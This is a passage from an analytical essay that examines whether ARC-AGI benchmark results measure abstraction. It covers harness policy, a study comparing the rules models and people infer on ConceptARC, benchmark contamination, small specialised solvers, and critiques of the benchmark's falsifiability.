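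These two results don't fully support either conclusion. Neither game is among the three that the paper says the builders used, so the 97.1% could reflect successful transfer. A high score on one game shows that the model could read that game's frames, but not necessarily those of other games. The claim about the interface looks weaker after OpenAI's experiment, in which two interface settings nearly tripled a model's score.

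When OpenAI published its result, Chollet explained which harnesses and settings he considered acceptable, and the foundation's later policy broadly follows his criteria. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but considered it tolerable if the settings and costs are published.

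*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness on the wrong side of that line. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The builders could study the games in advance, and they used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games with scores below 80, keeping the better result. Still, the model's weights were the same as in the 13.3% run.

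Chollet's line may move, and a technique forbidden one year could become a permitted model setting the next. The foundation expects companies to build good ideas from outside harnesses into their commercial models, as they did with chain-of-thought prompting. That technique began as a way to get models to reason step by step and later became part of how companies train them.

When judging abstraction, whether a feature supplies part of the answer matters more than who built it. Retained reasoning gives the model only what it has already worked out, not new information about the game. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, since the human testers did not forget their thoughts after each move. The standard score mixes the skill of discovering how a game works with the separate skill of keeping good notes. ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence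 should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable demand, and Astra met it in part by inventing a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans.

### What a low score can rule out

A low score shows that a model, set up in a particular way, does not solve the tasks. That is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on that setup, and it may also be enough to reject a claim of general intelligence. anokas asks whether trouble with large text grids is a defect of the benchmark or of the model, and notes that it's not unreasonable to expect a general intelligence to handle them.

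A low score on one presentation of a puzzle can't establish that the model is unable to find the rules. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter on the same games. Older models, though, still failed many puzzles after researchers removed an obstacle. GPT-4 failed 27 of 50 easy tasks even when it had a list of the objects, and GPT-4o failed half of the small puzzles that it saw correctly.

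GPT-4's results on horizontal and vertical tasks are harder to classify. It could clearly infer a filling rule, since it did so 46 times out of 50. But recognizing the same relation in a new arrangement is part of what people mean by abstraction, and GPT-4 did that only once when the tasks were rotated a quarter turn.

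## Whether correct answers come from the intended abstractions

By 2025, the best reasoning models could match people on simple ARC-style puzzles, provided they received the grids as text. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, checked whether the models had found the same rules as people. In their terms, performance is how well a solver does on a test, and competence is the general ability behind it. (LeGris and colleagues used "competence" differently, for whether any human can solve a task at all.)

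### Judging the rule as well as the grid

The tasks came from ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the ARC format. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle, which makes 480 tasks. Each model had one attempt at each task and had to give both the output grid and a rule in words. The human results came from an earlier study, in which online participants saw the puzzles as pictures.

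| Correct grids | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's author had in mind, an unintended rule fits the demonstrations through some other pattern, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

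In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude's rule did that. Gemini's rule instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that encodes each object's colour, and removed the first two. This rule fits all the demonstrations only because of which numbers happen to encode the colours, and it produced the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude took the least frequent values and picked the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

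The next table shows the rules behind correct grids. The models worked from text and could use Python.

| Rules behind correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, but that is unlikely, since 91% of the human rules they could classify were intended.

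### Too high on text, too low on images

When tasks are presented as text, accuracy includes correct answers that models reached through unintended rules. Multiplying o3's accuracy by its share of intended rules puts it at 55% of tasks with both the right grid and the intended rule. The same calculation for people gives 54% to 68%, depending on how the unclassified rules are counted. By this stricter measure, o3 is no longer clearly ahead of people and may be well behind.

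Many unintended rules did fail on the test grids. More than half of o3's wrong grids on text (52.1%) came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. The shares imply that o3 stated an unintended rule on about 137 tasks and still got the right grid on 76 of them, or 55%. When it stated the intended rule, it got the right grid about 96% of the time. More test grids per puzzle would probably expose more unintended rules.

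When tasks were shown as images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks but solved only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often misjudged the grid's size or put objects slightly out of place. Python helped o3 most, probably because o3 could use it to read the picture with image-processing software. Wang and colleagues had also found that perception held models back, but Beger and colleagues had more direct evidence because they could see the rules the models stated.

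Accuracy can also understate how well a model does on text tasks. Claude often added brackets or commas to its grids, which the official scoring method counts as errors. When Claude worked without Python, accepting those answers would raise its score from 60.2% to 72.5%.

### How far to trust the stated rules

A model's stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer. The researchers checked whether each output grid, right or wrong, followed from the rule the model gave, and it did in more than 90% of cases. This makes the rules a reasonable guide to how the model reached its answers, although a model could still find a grid some other way and describe a matching rule afterwards.

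Pairs of judges agreed on about 85% of a sample of rules, but a bigger problem is that "unintended" covers rules of very different quality. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule erased magenta cells next to an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. The judges called this unintended, but being connected to the edge through empty space is close to a definition of being outside. Such a rule could work on many new grids, unlike a rule based on colour numbers.

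The comparison with people is also imperfect because people saw colours and models saw digits. People given digits might also use numerical shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. The researchers reply that earlier claims about humanlike abstraction in models relied on the same text format. The earlier study also collected people's rules only for correct grids, so nobody knows how often people found the intended rule but still got the grid wrong.

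The results also don't show that a model solves a task the same way every time. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only about 55% of the tasks. The models date from 2025, and the share of unintended rules may be quite different in current ones.

The same team ran a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, using the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as a question mark or a percent sign, which leaves the puzzle unchanged. The average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

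GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when other characters replaced the usual digits, so most of its success didn't depend on the digits. Beger and colleagues conclude from the drop that training on ARC tasks has overfitted the model to them. But part of the drop may have occurred because some characters can be harder for language models to read as a grid. GPT-4's score had also changed with the way Xu and colleagues wrote the cells.

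### Familiarity with the benchmark

The transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names unprompted also suggests that the model was exposed to ARC data during training. ARC Prize (2025) concluded in its review of the 2025 competition that the model had learned enough about ARC data to recognize the format from bare arrays of digits.

ARC Prize says reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from what they have seen, and it regards this as real progress. But the same ability lets a model "overfit" a benchmark without memorizing answers if the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough. ARC Prize isn't sure how much this has raised scores.

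The symbol test gives a rough estimate of how much familiarity with the digits helped one model. It can't measure the effect of familiarity with the kinds of rule ARC uses, because replacing the digits doesn't change the rules. A model trained on thousands of tasks about symmetry, containment and bouncing lines keeps the advantage of that training whatever symbols are used.

### Small solvers and what they need

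Some systems solve many ARC tasks and can do almost nothing else. The blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It learned from about a thousand puzzles, and its training included the demonstrations from the tasks it was tested on, but not the answers to those tasks.

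The developer also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When the network received each cell's position along a single line instead of in several dimensions, its score fell to 24%, which again shows how much the score depends on how a grid is presented. When it had to learn each task separately, its score fell to 20%, so much of the score came from what the tasks have in common. According to the post, every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. If so, each task's rule is mostly a new combination of familiar parts.

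Still, these networks do much of their learning at test time. A model card, *arc tiny transformer models*, reports that a network with 50 million parameters scored 9% on the same ARC-AGI-1 set without further training. It scored 47.75% after training on the test tasks' demonstrations and producing 128 candidate answers from altered versions of each task.

Small models also solve some tasks that are not public. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that another small model scored 32% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on that of ARC-AGI-2. An even smaller system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a task. It learns from one puzzle at a time and, ARC Prize reports, solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

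*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents AlexNot, a system without neural networks that searches for a short program that reproduces the demonstrations. Pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% (16 of 120 tasks) on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. It did so even though ARC Prize had removed every task that the 2020 competition entries solved from the evaluation sets to defeat brute-force search.

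These results make it hard to treat a moderate score as a sign of general ability. A network trained without any language data can solve over 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Specialized methods may score much higher, since Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the 2026 competition results, which were as high as 91.25%.

These results are much weaker evidence against the claim that the tasks require learning. CompressARC starts with very little knowledge or practice, so by Chollet's definition its 20% score may be more impressive than a much higher score from a language model trained on vast amounts of text and code. AlexNot is a less clear case because its developers wrote the pattern detectors, so they deserve some of the credit for its score.

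### The kind of abstraction ARC tests

Even a solver that always found the intended rule would have shown only certain kinds of abstraction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes perceptual from conceptual abstraction. Perceptual abstraction lets someone see that two different shapes are both triangles. Conceptual abstraction groups things by features that aren't visible, as when someone classes a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick as measuring instruments. The paper places ARC between the two but much closer to the perceptual kind, whereas science and mathematics rely mainly on the conceptual kind.

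Arkoudas and Batzoglou draw on research into human intelligence tests. One widely used theory divides fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, into deductive reasoning (which tests mostly measure with words), quantitative reasoning, and inductive reasoning (which tests often measure with figures). ARC covers only inductive reasoning. Decades of research have validated Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best-known test of that type, but psychologists still advise against using it alone to estimate general intelligence. Unlike Raven's test, ARC requires solvers to build an answer instead of choosing one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou know of no evidence that ARC scores track fluid intelligence in people, and Chollet acknowledged the same lack of evidence in 2019.

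They also question the exclusion of language, which they consider a basic human capacity and central to reasoning. Language still plays an indirect role, because many of the best systems solve the puzzles by writing Python, which their models learned from huge amounts of existing code.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's criticism is strong against any claim that ARC measures abstraction in general, since even ConceptARC's concepts are mostly spatial. The criticism is weaker against Chollet and colleagues' description of the series as a measure of generalizing from a few examples to new tasks, which they call "a core aspect of intelligence". It also applies less well to ARC-AGI-3, where players have to infer goals and mechanisms they can't see directly on the screen. Arkoudas and Batzoglou present the criticism alongside their own benchmark, which tests formal proofs and so covers mainly deduction.

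### What passing is supposed to prove

The best defence of ARC-AGI is that its makers make weaker claims about what a pass shows than critics often assume. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* summarises Chollet's position that fluid intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Solving the first two versions shows that a system has some fluid intelligence, but not how much. Case and Danger likewise describe the original benchmark as a test for the bare minimum, and compare it to MNIST, a basic test of reading handwritten digits.

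ARC Prize applied the same standard to GPT-6 Astra and did not call it an AGI when it reached 99.9%. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

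On this view, the benchmark is useful if it shows when AI gains an ability it lacked. ARC Prize maintains that it did this when reasoning systems arrived in 2024. Later events support this claim. In the year after o3-preview's jump in scores, reasoning systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at a major programming contest. But benchmark scores can also depend on grid size, training data and other things besides abstraction, so a benchmark can detect such a change without showing that the change was in abstraction.

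### Whether any result could count against it

Some critics say the foundation moves the goalposts by introducing a new version whenever AI beats the old one. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports Chollet's reply that he planned the new versions before AI beat the old ones. He says ARC-AGI-1 predates large language models, and that he announced ARC-AGI-2 before ChatGPT came out and ARC-AGI-3 before models had mastered ARC-AGI-2.

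These dates are good evidence against the suspicion that each new version was made to explain away the defeat of the last one. The post's claim that the benchmark doesn't target the weaknesses of language models is harder to accept. ARC Prize lists among its changes for ARC-AGI-2 new tasks designed "to challenge AI reasoning systems based on study". This is a sensible way to find remaining gaps, but a low score on such tasks shows only that a gap exists. It gives little idea of how often a model would fail on tasks chosen without its weaknesses in mind.

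A related charge is that the claim behind the series is unfalsifiable. Some of ARC Prize's claims can be falsified. Within about six months of ARC-AGI-3's launch, Astra disproved ARC Prize's forecast about action efficiency, and ARC Prize reported the result itself.

The claim that a residual gap remains is harder to refute. A single task that is easy for people and hard for AI would confirm it, but failing to find one might only mean that the designers haven't searched long enough. Neither Chollet's statement nor the foundation's definition of AGI specifies how long they would have to search before concluding that none exists.

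The charge applies most strongly to the claim that a high score shows fluid intelligence. ARC Prize attributes high scores on the static versions partly to real adaptation and partly to overfitting. Both explanations are plausible, but without an estimate of how much each contributes, together they can explain almost any score. The claim would be easier to test if ARC Prize predicted in advance how much of its score a model should keep after a change such as replacing the digits with symbols.

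Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, though ARC Prize had released no official material on it when they wrote. ARC Prize has confirmed only that it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. These abilities differ from working out a hidden rule, so poor early results on such a test would not show that models' success on the earlier versions lacked abstraction.
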